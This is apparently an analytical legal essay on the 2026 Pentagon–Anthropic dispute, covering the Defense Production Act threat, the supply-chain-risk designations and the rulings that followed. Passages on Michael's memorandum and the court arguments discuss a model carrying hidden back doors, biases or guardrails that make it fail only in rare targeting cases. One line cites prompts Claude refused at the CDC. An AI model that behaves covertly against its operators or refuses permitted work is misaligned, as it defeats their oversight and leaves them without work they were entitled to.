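Retraining would also have raised the unsettled First Amendment question of whether a developer expresses itself through the way it trains a model. If it does, making Anthropic train Claude to help with tasks the company objects to would be compelled speech. Anthropic could cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites with messages she disagreed with. It could also cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which recognised that a social network can express itself by choosing and arranging other people's posts, though several justices in that case doubted how far this protection extends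 to decisions made by algorithms.

The government could rely on *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), in which law schools objected to a federal law that cut funding to universities if they did not give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that hosting recruiters was conduct rather than speech, and that nobody would think the schools agreed with the military's policies. The government could similarly argue that a model that sorts intelligence or suggests targets on a classified network is a tool for its operator, and that nobody outside the Pentagon would see its answers. For most military uses, that seems the better argument. Anthropic's position would be stronger if the government made it train Claude to defend particular opinions or to tell users that autonomous weapons are safe.

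Anthropic would have had a weak compelled-speech defence if the government had forced it to drop only the contract limits. The model's answers would have stayed the same, and Anthropic could still have publicly opposed how the military used them.

### Essential and a risk at the same time

When Amodei refused on February 26, he called Hegseth's two threats "inherently contradictory", because a supply-chain-risk designation would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, while an order under the Act would treat Claude as essential to it. Rozenshtein had made the same point the day before, and Judge Lin later noted the contradiction too.

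The contradiction is clearest for a new version of Claude. An order to supply or retrain the model would have made the military depend on work Anthropic did unwillingly. Yet the government later defended the designation by arguing that Anthropic might alter a future model before delivering it. Officials who believed that would have had little reason to compel Anthropic to supply one.

The legal conflict is smaller than Amodei's phrase suggests. To issue a rated order, the president only has to consider the contract "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", not find that the product is irreplaceable. The military uses rated orders to buy many things it could get elsewhere.

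The government's best reply is that a supplier can be a risk because the military depends on it. If units plan their operations around Claude, and Anthropic can forbid some of those operations, the Pentagon has a weakness it would not have with a supplier it hardly used. The government could use a Defense Production Act order to keep Claude available in the short term, then end the dependence by designating Anthropic a risk. The Pentagon's decision to keep using Claude for up to 180 days while removing it fits this explanation.

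But the reply doesn't explain why signing a clause would have solved the problem. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses" by the Friday deadline, the Pentagon would have kept buying the same model from the same company, with the same staff training the next version. That suggests Hegseth was worried about the contract terms rather than sabotage. That worry could justify choosing another supplier, and perhaps trying to compel Anthropic, but it is a poor reason to call the company a security threat.

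### Why Hegseth did not carry out the threat

When the deadline passed on February 27, Trump and Hegseth moved to cut Anthropic off instead of using the Act. No official is known to have publicly explained why. Trump also warned that day that he would use the full power of the presidency to make Anthropic comply if it was unhelpful while agencies phased out its products, but he did not mention the Act.

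The government most likely did not carry out the threat because the Pentagon had other suppliers. By February 25, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. Anthropic had also promised to help with a switch, so the Pentagon did not need an order to prevent a sudden loss of service.

Using the Act would also have been risky. Bullock expected Anthropic to obey under protest to avoid criminal penalties and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days. A ruling against the government could have limited a law that the Pentagon needs for munitions, minerals and software.

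Using the Act also carried a political risk. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, warned that Hegseth would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind the Act if he used it against American companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The Act was then due to expire in September, so the administration would soon need votes to renew it.

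Hegseth may never have intended to issue an order. Baker had written that having a possible power can be "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation without invoking the law". Rozenshtein thought the legal uncertainty might be the point, since a threat only has to be believable enough to change a company's behaviour. The threat did not change Anthropic's behaviour, but a smaller company that depended on the Pentagon for most of its revenue might well have signed.

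### Expiry and renewal

Most of the Act's powers are temporary, and Congress has recently renewed them for only a few months at a time. In December 2025 it moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, then moved it to December 11. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the stopgap became law on September 2.

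As of November 30, Congress had not passed another stopgap. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that the White House had suggested funding the government until March 31, while some Democrats preferred a date in February. Either version could extend the Act again, but only if Congress includes a clause that does so.

A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the Act to September 30, 2031 and restrict the president's use of Title I to national emergencies he had declared, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 on April 15, seven weeks after Hegseth's threat, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate by mid-August. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print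 119–33* (Palmer, 2026), proposed in June, would set the same expiry date without any new limits.

The House bill would have made Hegseth's threat harder to carry out, but not impossible. Presidents can declare national emergencies on their own authority, and Trump has done so often. He would have had to tie the order for Claude to a particular emergency, which would have given Anthropic something specific to challenge in court. The bill would not settle whether a usage policy is part of a product, or whether the government can order a company to retrain a model.

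Much of the argument over renewing the Act concerns its Title III money, which the government can use for loans and purchases. The administration has spent some of it on energy projects, including $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York (Roll Call, *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, 2026). In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion under the Act for 2027, more than twice what Congress had provided since 2020.

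If the Act lapses on December 11, the president will lose the power to issue new priority and allocation orders under the provisions Hegseth could have used. The government could still prosecute a company for disobeying an earlier order, and Title VII allows it to demand information for another two years. The liability shield has no expiry date.

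## The supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic, 2026

Between February 27 and March 4, 2026, the government took three separate actions against Anthropic that people often confuse. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that military contractors must stop doing business with the company. Hegseth then issued two formal designations, under separate statutes, that were much narrower than his announcement.

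### Two posts and two designations

Trump posted his order on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and said the government would never do business with it again. Agencies that relied on Claude, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out.

The order applied to the government's own use of Claude and cited no statute. *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026), published before the formal designations, found no apparent legal basis for the order. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) allows a government-wide exclusion only if the defense secretary, the homeland security secretary and the director of national intelligence each issue an order after giving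 the company notice and a chance to respond.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" in a post on X. He directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and announced that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic."

Read literally, that sentence could have shut Anthropic down, because Anthropic runs its models on computers owned by Amazon and Google, both large Pentagon contractors. Endrias and Rozenshtein point out that Congress passed a law to impose comparable restrictions on Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no such law to rely on.

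The formal designations are dated March 3, and Anthropic received them on March 4. That morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, had sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here." On March 5, the Pentagon announced that it had "officially informed" the company, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

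The designation under section 3252 excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems. The one under section 4713 of FASCSA covered all the company's products and services and used every kind of exclusion that section allows. Neither repeated the ban on all commercial activity.

### What the two statutes require

In 2010, Congress passed the law that became section 3252 because it feared that a globalised technology industry had left military systems open to attack. It passed FASCSA in 2018 after concerns about Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company, and the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

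| | Section 3252 | FASCSA (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of risk | "An adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it, so as to spy on, disrupt or degrade it | "Any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it, so as to spy on, disrupt or manipulate it |
| Systems covered | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command of forces and weapons, and technology bought to go into them | Information technology products and services more generally |
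| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings, after a joint recommendation from the chief acquisition and information officers that identifies a significant risk |
| Notice | To committees of Congress; none to the company beforehand | To the company, normally with the reasons and 30 days to respond |
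| Urgency exception | None, because the company has no right to advance notice | The secretary can act first and complete the missing steps later |
| Reviewing court | A federal district court, though the statute restricts review if the secretary limits disclosure of the decision | The D.C. Circuit |

A company has 60 days from receiving notice to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

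Section 3252 covers risks from "an adversary", while section 4713 covers risks from "any person", and the difference matters for an American supplier. Section 3252 doesn't define "adversary", but Endrias and Rozenshtein argue that next to words like "sabotage" it must mean someone with hostile intent, not a supplier in a contract dispute. Under section 4713, the government doesn't have to show that the supplier is an adversary, but it still has to show a risk of sabotage, malice or manipulation. Judge Rita Lin later found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in section 3252, while the D.C. Circuit found that the use of Claude presented a risk covered by section 4713.

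Before 2026, the only publicly known exclusion under either law was a September 2025 FASCSA order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties. The order applied only to contracts with the intelligence agencies. No American company is known to have received a designation before Anthropic.

Hegseth skipped the 30-day notice by invoking section 4713's urgency exception. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), his entire explanation was one sentence saying that an urgent national security interest required immediate action. The March 4 notice did not mention the exception or give reasons for the designation. Anthropic received the documents containing those reasons on March 19, hours before the government's first response was due in the D.C. Circuit.

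Section 4713 also requires the joint recommendation before the secretary decides. Hegseth called his decision "final" on February 27, but his officials' recommendation is dated March 3.

The claim of urgency is hard to reconcile with a six-month phase-out. Waiting 30 days for Anthropic's reply would, at worst, have delayed the removal by a month. The Pentagon could argue that it had to start at once because replacing Claude in the middle of a military campaign would take months, but it could have begun testing other models without the designation.

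Both statutes also required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Neither his letters to Congress nor the supporting documents list the alternatives the Pentagon considered. Anthropic named several possible alternatives, including cancelling its contracts, negotiating its removal as a subcontractor, or limiting the designation to projects that might involve autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The government had some reason to want more than a cancellation. Much of the military used Claude through other companies' software, and ending the Pentagon's own agreement would have left Claude in those products until each contractor agreed to remove it.

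### The case in Michael's memorandum

Michael gave the reasons for the designations in a four-page memorandum. The Pentagon's regulations for section 3252 call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael was the under secretary for research and engineering and had been negotiating with Anthropic for three months.

Michael began by saying that AI models are opaque. Engineers cannot predict from a model's weights how it will behave in every situation. He wrote that models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or back doors. He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

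According to the memorandum, Anthropic could use this power to disable Claude, or secretly change its behaviour, before or during a military operation. Michael treated the company's limits on use as an attempt to gain an "operational veto".

He based his distrust on Anthropic's conduct, which he said had turned a manageable business negotiation into an unacceptable threat in stages. By his account, Anthropic first insisted on terms stricter than the law, then asked for what he called an approval role in operations. In the final weeks, he said, it used the talks for its own public relations and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders had made this worse by questioning, during active military operations, a use of Claude that their existing terms clearly permitted. He meant the executive's remark to a software supplier, although Amodei had already assured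 the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

The court record contradicts much of the technical case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic has no access to a model it has delivered and that the model does not change on its own, so Anthropic could neither disable it nor make it drift. The Pentagon's documents do not even outline a back door that would get around this. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies also test each new model with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, and Michael did not explain why they would miss hidden biases.

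By the summer, the government had fallen back on its better argument, that Anthropic could alter a future model before delivering it. Lawfare summarises the concern as undisclosed guardrails in the company's products. Testing would probably catch a model that refused common military tasks, but it might well miss one that performed badly only in rare situations, such as choosing a particular kind of target.

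Anthropic replied that a saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms instead of arguing in public. This answers the charge of sabotage well but the worry about guardrails less well, because a company can openly object to a use and also train its model to avoid it.

The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular rested on distrust of the company. Some of the government's conduct is hard to explain if that distrust was as deep as Michael wrote. In June 2025, it approved Claude for use with sensitive unclassified military data, when the two disputed limits were already in force. After the designations, several agencies discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

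### What contractors could still do

The formal designations left contractors much more freedom than Hegseth's post implied. A contractor that read only the post would have thought it had to choose between Anthropic and the military.

| What a military contractor wants to do | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation | Hegseth's ban of February 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build Claude into a national security system | Barred | Barred | Barred |
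| Use Claude in work on another Pentagon contract | Generally allowed | Barred, by the Pentagon's account | Barred |
| Use Claude for civilian customers or its own office work | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| Sell computing power to Anthropic | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |

Section 3252 lets the Pentagon exclude a company when it chooses suppliers for a covered system, and tell a main contractor not to use that company as a subcontractor on such a system. The regulations don't cover equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to its contract. Lin found nothing in the statute that lets the secretary force contractors to stop dealing with a company if they do no work on covered systems.

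The section 4713 designation applies to many more contracts. The government told the D.C. Circuit that contractors "may not use [Anthropic's] products while working on Department contracts." A contractor's engineer could therefore use Claude to write software for a bank but not for a military payroll system, even though payroll has nothing to do with intelligence or weapons.

That distinction is harder to apply inside a company. A firm that gives all its programmers the same coding tool would have to separate its military teams from the rest, and it may be cheaper to drop Claude altogether. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members also had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help.

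In theory, a designation under section 4713 could also spread beyond the Pentagon. FASCSA set up a council of agencies that share information about risky suppliers, and Anthropic warned that the council's process could lead to the company's exclusion across the government.

### Agencies and companies drop Claude

Civilian agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's post. The General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI platform for federal staff, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model.

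During the following week, the Treasury removed Claude from its systems, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it, and Homeland Security leaders ordered firewall blocks. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, sent Anthropic stop-work orders. These agencies were following the president's post rather than the section 3252 designation, which applies only to the Pentagon.

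Private companies also acted before seeing a formal designation. An investor in defence start-ups told CNBC that ten of the companies it backed had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief. Reuters reported on March 3 that Lockheed Martin and other contractors were expected to remove Anthropic's technology.

The damage spread to work unrelated to the military. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Investors raised similar concerns, although Lin's account of the harm includes no lost investments.

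Anthropic said the full set of measures could cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from military contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon, and cut its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The Pentagon also cancelled its own two-year agreement with Anthropic, but that was worth at most $200 million, so nearly all of the feared loss would have come from other customers.

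Anthropic made the estimate of billions while it was suing, and assumed that every measure would remain in force. Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation on March 26, less than a month after the first of them. The section 4713 designation alone would probably cost Anthropic much less, because contractors can still use Claude in their other work.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

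In the first week of March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny. The order also required officials to write the restriction into all current and future contracts.

The military was already using Claude in its operations. Endrias and Rozenshtein cite a Wall Street Journal report that American forces used Anthropic's technology in strikes on Iran hours after Trump announced his ban. Later in March, Air Force Times (2026) reported that some military users were delaying the removal, while others were preparing to return to Claude if the dispute ended. An IT contractor told the paper that Claude was the best model available and that Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, often gave inconsistent answers.

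The 180 days ran out at the start of September. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said all the work on Maven, the Palantir software the military uses to analyse intelligence, had moved "months ago".

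In October, the BBC's sources gave a different account, saying the military had still been using Claude into late September. The BBC's report, also published by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), agreed that the Pentagon had by then stopped using Anthropic's tools and had to move Maven's intelligence analysis to other models.

Michael's own figure of 90% means some classified work still depended on Claude in mid-September, so the disagreement is over when Maven stopped using it. Michael and Palantir both had an interest in making the change look quick and easy. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

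It is also unclear whether the military lost much by switching. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Another official, speaking anonymously, told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could match four hours of work on government systems. But that official mostly blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, which could not run agents or connect to an email inbox, so Claude might have been little better under the same limits.

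Michael also told reporters that the Pentagon would have been wrong to rely on a single model even without the dispute with Anthropic. Using several suppliers reduces the harm that any one company can do by refusing a task or falling behind its rivals. The Pentagon could have used several suppliers without declaring Anthropic a security risk.

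## The court cases over the designation, March to December 2026

Anthropic challenged both designations in court on March 9, 2026, five days after receiving them. Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the section 3252 designation, President Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. But two of three D.C. Circuit judges in Washington upheld the section 4713 designation. That designation covers more of the Pentagon's contracts, so the California ruling did not get Claude back into military work.

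### Why there were two cases

Challenges under section 4713 go straight to the D.C. Circuit. Section 3252 doesn't specify a court, so Anthropic could sue in the federal district court in San Francisco, its home city, and challenge Trump's order and Hegseth's ban in the same case.

Lin was reviewing three government actions, which the government's lawyers conceded she should consider together, but the D.C. Circuit had to rule only on the section 4713 designation. The D.C. Circuit judges could still treat Trump's and Hegseth's posts as evidence of motive, but they were not deciding whether the posts were lawful.

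### The first rulings

On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking all three actions while the case went on. She called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*. In her opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026), she noted that under Trump's order even the National Endowment for the Arts could no longer use Claude to design its website.

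Lin was more cautious about section 3252. Techdirt's *Hegseth's War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment* quotes her assuming "without deciding" that an American company could be an "adversary". Even on that assumption, she thought the law dealt with covert acts and hacks, and Anthropic had taken its position openly.

The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency order suspending the injunction. The omission looks odd for a department facing an urgent threat, but the section 4713 designation was still in force and gave the Pentagon most of the protection it wanted. Both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision.

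Anthropic had also asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 designation, but the court refused on April 8 (D.C. Circuit, 2026). Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the judges accepted the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, and thought the balance favoured the government. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

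"Contained" was a fair description by then, because Lin had already blocked the measures that threatened Anthropic's business outside the Pentagon. The other half of the comparison is weaker, because suspending the designation would not have made the Pentagon use Claude or stopped it from buying other models.

The order did not settle whether the designation was legal, but it hinted that Anthropic's free speech claim might be weak. The judges described a refusal by Anthropic as the "impetus" for Hegseth's decision, according to the text reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). A company that loses business for refusing something has a much weaker free speech claim than one that loses business for what it said.

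### The final rulings

Lin decided the California case on August 27 without a trial because the two sides agreed on the main facts. The D.C. Circuit ruled on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The two courts reached opposite results on every claim they had in common.

| Anthropic's claim | Lin, in California | D.C. Circuit majority |
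|---|---|---|
| The government punished it for its speech | Won | Lost |
| It had no notice or chance to respond | Won | Lost |
| It does not fit the definition of a supply-chain risk | Won, under section 3252 | Lost, under section 4713 |
| The Pentagon skipped required steps | Won | Lost |
| The decision was arbitrary | Won | Lost |
| The president exceeded his powers | Lost | Not part of the case |

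Lin entered final judgment the same day, according to *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026). She refused the government's request for a seven-day pause because the government had obeyed her preliminary injunction for five months without identifying any harm from doing so.

### Whether the government punished speech

The government did not dispute that its actions would deter others from speaking. It argued that there had been no speech to punish, since Anthropic had only turned down a contract term. Lin disagreed, relying on *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a public-sector union's bargaining over pay and benefits as speech on matters of great public concern. Dario Amodei had argued, to officials and in public, about how far a government should use AI for surveillance and killing. Lin did not think the argument lost protection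 just because a contract was at stake.

Lin based her finding that the penalties were linked to Anthropic's speech partly on their timing. Nobody in the Pentagon had mentioned a supply-chain risk until newspapers covered the dispute, and the penalties came the day after Amodei's public refusal. This evidence is weaker than Lin made it sound. Amodei refused the contract and criticised the government in the same statement, and the penalties also came on the day Hegseth's deadline expired, so the timing does little to show whether they were a response to the refusal or to the criticism.

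The Pentagon's own memorandum is better evidence that its concern went beyond the contract term. In it, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the department, and he listed the company's conduct in the press among the reasons its risk level had risen.

The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly. It said it would have. Lin gave several reasons for doubting that:

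- The military had used Claude under the same two limits for two years, and had praised the model and given the company a high-level clearance.
- In a court filing, the government said it feared that Anthropic would secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this as a concession that accepting the clause on February 27 would not have saved the company.
- Michael kept negotiating by email, with apparent optimism, while Hegseth and Trump were announcing penalties in public.

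The government drew the opposite conclusion from the emails, arguing that officials who wanted to punish speech would have broken off the talks. Lin thought the Pentagon would have quietly made a deal once it had punished Anthropic in public. Both explanations fit the emails. The court filing hurt the government's case more, because Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that it could avoid the designation by signing.

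Katsas and Rao found no retaliation because they attributed the section 4713 designation to the refusal itself. That explanation is more plausible for this designation than for Trump's order. A department that cannot get the terms it wants has an ordinary reason to remove the product from its own systems, including software its contractors supply, but not to stop an arts agency from using it. However, the explanation doesn't account for Michael's complaints about the press, which were part of the case for both designations.

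### The dispute over the Pickering test

In California, the government also argued that even if it had reacted to speech, Lin should apply the lenient test that courts use for public employees and contractors. The test comes from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), in which a school board had dismissed a teacher for criticising its spending in a letter to a newspaper. A court first checks whether the speech concerned a public matter. It then asks whether the government's interest in running its operations outweighs the speaker's interest in speaking.

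Lin held that *Pickering* did not apply. Courts had used that test for actions an employer or customer takes, such as ending a contract or declining to award one. But Trump had permanently shut Anthropic out of every federal agency, and Hegseth had told private companies to stop dealing with it. The government's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the test does not cover actions other than keeping or ending a contract.

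In case a higher court disagreed, Lin also applied the *Pickering* balancing test, and Anthropic still won. She rejected the argument that Anthropic was airing a private grievance about one contract, because the company was discussing limits on the government's use of the most advanced AI. The government said it had lost trust in Anthropic, citing the company's questions about military uses, its usage policy, the prompts that Claude had refused at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and an executive's remark about a military operation. Lin accepted that national security was a weighty interest, but she found the penalties far broader than needed to guard against a poisoned model.

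She also had to deal with a recent Ninth Circuit ruling against a federal employees' union. The judges in that case found that an executive order was not retaliatory, although officials had made hostile remarks about the union in their talking points. The order itself contained nothing hostile and had a plausible security purpose. In Anthropic's case, the directives themselves contained hostile language.

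At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president. The government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. The answer should have been easy, since *Pickering* gives the government more freedom to manage its contractors but does not let it silence them as an end in itself.

The test would probably help the government more if it were applied only to the section 4713 designation. That designation controls which products the Pentagon and its contractors use on Pentagon work, which is close to what a customer does. The D.C. Circuit's majority took a similar view. If a vendor challenges a narrow exclusion, a court is therefore likely to give real weight to the Pentagon's operational reasons, even if officials were also annoyed by what the vendor said.

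### Due process

The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to tell people its case against them and hear their answer before it takes away something they have a right to. Damage to reputation alone does not trigger this requirement. A company must show that the government also changed the company's legal position, a test lawyers call "stigma-plus".

Lin's leading example was *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), about a law that let officials publicly name people as excessive drinkers and barred others from selling them alcohol. Anthropic had a closer precedent in *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit decided nine days before Lin's ruling. The Pentagon had put Hesai on a list of "Chinese military companies", which harmed its reputation and took away its access to certain government contracts. The judges held that Hesai had a right to see the unclassified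 evidence and respond before the Pentagon listed it.

By the same reasoning, Lin found that Anthropic had lost its good reputation and its right to compete for federal work. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave that little weight because her injunction had blocked most of the penalties by then.

Officials can act first in a real emergency, for instance by freezing a suspected terrorist group's money before it disappears. Lin saw no emergency here. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude and decides when to install it, so it had plenty of time to exchange letters about a worry over future versions.

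This is the most persuasive part of her ruling. The government dropped Michael's claim that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation once the company explained in court that it could not reach a delivered model. A hearing before the designation would therefore have removed the central reason for it, or at least forced Michael to find a better one. Secrecy was not an obstacle either, since the government later filed the entire record on the public docket.

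The day after the *Hesai* ruling, Anthropic sent the D.C. Circuit a letter about a new decision, almost certainly *Hesai*. The letter did not persuade the majority, which found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) describes the majority as upholding an immediate exclusion on urgent security grounds.

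The government had a stronger argument on procedure in Washington than in California, because section 4713 has an exception for urgent cases. The Pentagon also reconsidered the designation and told Anthropic in early June that it would stand. Anthropic then filed a second petition, which the court combined with the first, and the court denied both. Still, a review by the department that ordered the exclusion, completed three months afterward, is a poor substitute for hearing the company beforehand.

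### Exceeding the statute and skipping steps

Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic was the easiest measure for Lin to set aside, because the government admitted that no law authorised it. Its lawyers asked her to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, but she refused. The Pentagon could have enforced the ban without an announcement by denying further contracts to companies that ignored it. Hegseth had also never withdrawn the ban. When Lin offered in March to block it by agreement, the lawyers declined and said the department "will take action as needed".

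The government conceded some procedural mistakes in the section 3252 designation but called them harmless. Michael said he had written the risk assessment himself because a 2025 reorganisation had moved AI risk assessments to his office. Lin answered that nobody had changed the rule giving that job to the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth had also not discussed any milder measures. The government argued that he was committed to the designation whatever the paperwork contained. That argument was risky because the law requires an official to reason through the decision. Lin held that Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information.

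She also found the designation arbitrary, meaning the Pentagon had not given a reasoned explanation that matched its evidence. The law allows officials to start out preferring a result. In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the Supreme Court accepted a decision that an agency had reconsidered for six weeks after its leaders made their preference known. In this case, Hegseth ordered the designation on a Friday, Michael dated his memorandum the following Monday, and Hegseth signed on Tuesday.

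Michael's account changed in court. On March 17 he swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he swore only that updates were a danger. Lin compared this with the 2019 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the Trump administration's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. In both cases the official reason did not match the evidence in the record about the decision.

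Officials' later interest in Anthropic's Mythos model did not fit the designation either. Lin cited news reports from April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so if the reports are right, one of the department's agencies was adopting a model from a supplier that the department's head had just called a danger. The government offered no explanation. It might have replied that analysts can use isolated computers to safely test a model that finds security flaws, but that this does not make it safe to rely on a model in combat.

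The D.C. Circuit's majority read the same memorandum differently, holding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude posed a risk covered by the statute, whether in the Pentagon's own systems or its contractors', according to Bot Mutiny, which quotes the opinion. The majority also considered it part of the secretary's job to weigh the dangers of a new technology. At the May hearing, Katsas had worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants", and Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks apply equally to the models that replaced Claude, so the majority was in effect deferring to the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic, which Lin had refused to do.

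Anthropic lost one argument in California, that the president has no power to tell every agency to stop using a company's products. Lin ruled that Anthropic had mentioned a few procurement laws only in passing and had not shown that Trump exceeded his constitutional authority. She still blocked his order, because it was retaliation and because Anthropic had no hearing. Neither objection would apply if a future president ordered agencies to stop using a model for neutral reasons, after hearing from the company.

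### Three readings of "supply chain risk"

Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert attacks by hostile parties. She relied on the word "adversary", on a report in which a Senate committee expressed concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code, and on the Pentagon's own 2012 instruction, which described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". She wrote that a supplier does not become an enemy by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on a contract term.

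Katsas read section 4713 as covering what a supplier might do to the product, whatever its motive, so a supplier that acts entirely from conscience can still be a supply-chain risk. Anthropic trains every new version of Claude and has strong views about how the military should use it, so it might build those views into a later version.

Henderson would have required hostile intent under the same statute. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she told the lawyers at the hearing, "I do not see any evidence of maliciousness", and called the designation a "spectacular overreach". The Clearinghouse's summary describes her as arguing that Anthropic did fit the definition, but this must be an error, since that view would have been a reason to join the majority.

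| | Lin | Katsas | Henderson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 | Section 4713 |
| What makes a supplier a risk | Covert sabotage by an adversary | The chance that it will alter how the product works | Hostile interference with the product |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is openly refusing a contract term enough? | No | It can support a finding of risk | No |

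The wording of section 4713 gives some support to both Katsas and Henderson. Two points favour Katsas. The section applies to "any person", and it puts "maliciously" before only one kind of conduct, introducing an unwanted function, although Congress could have made malice a condition for every kind.

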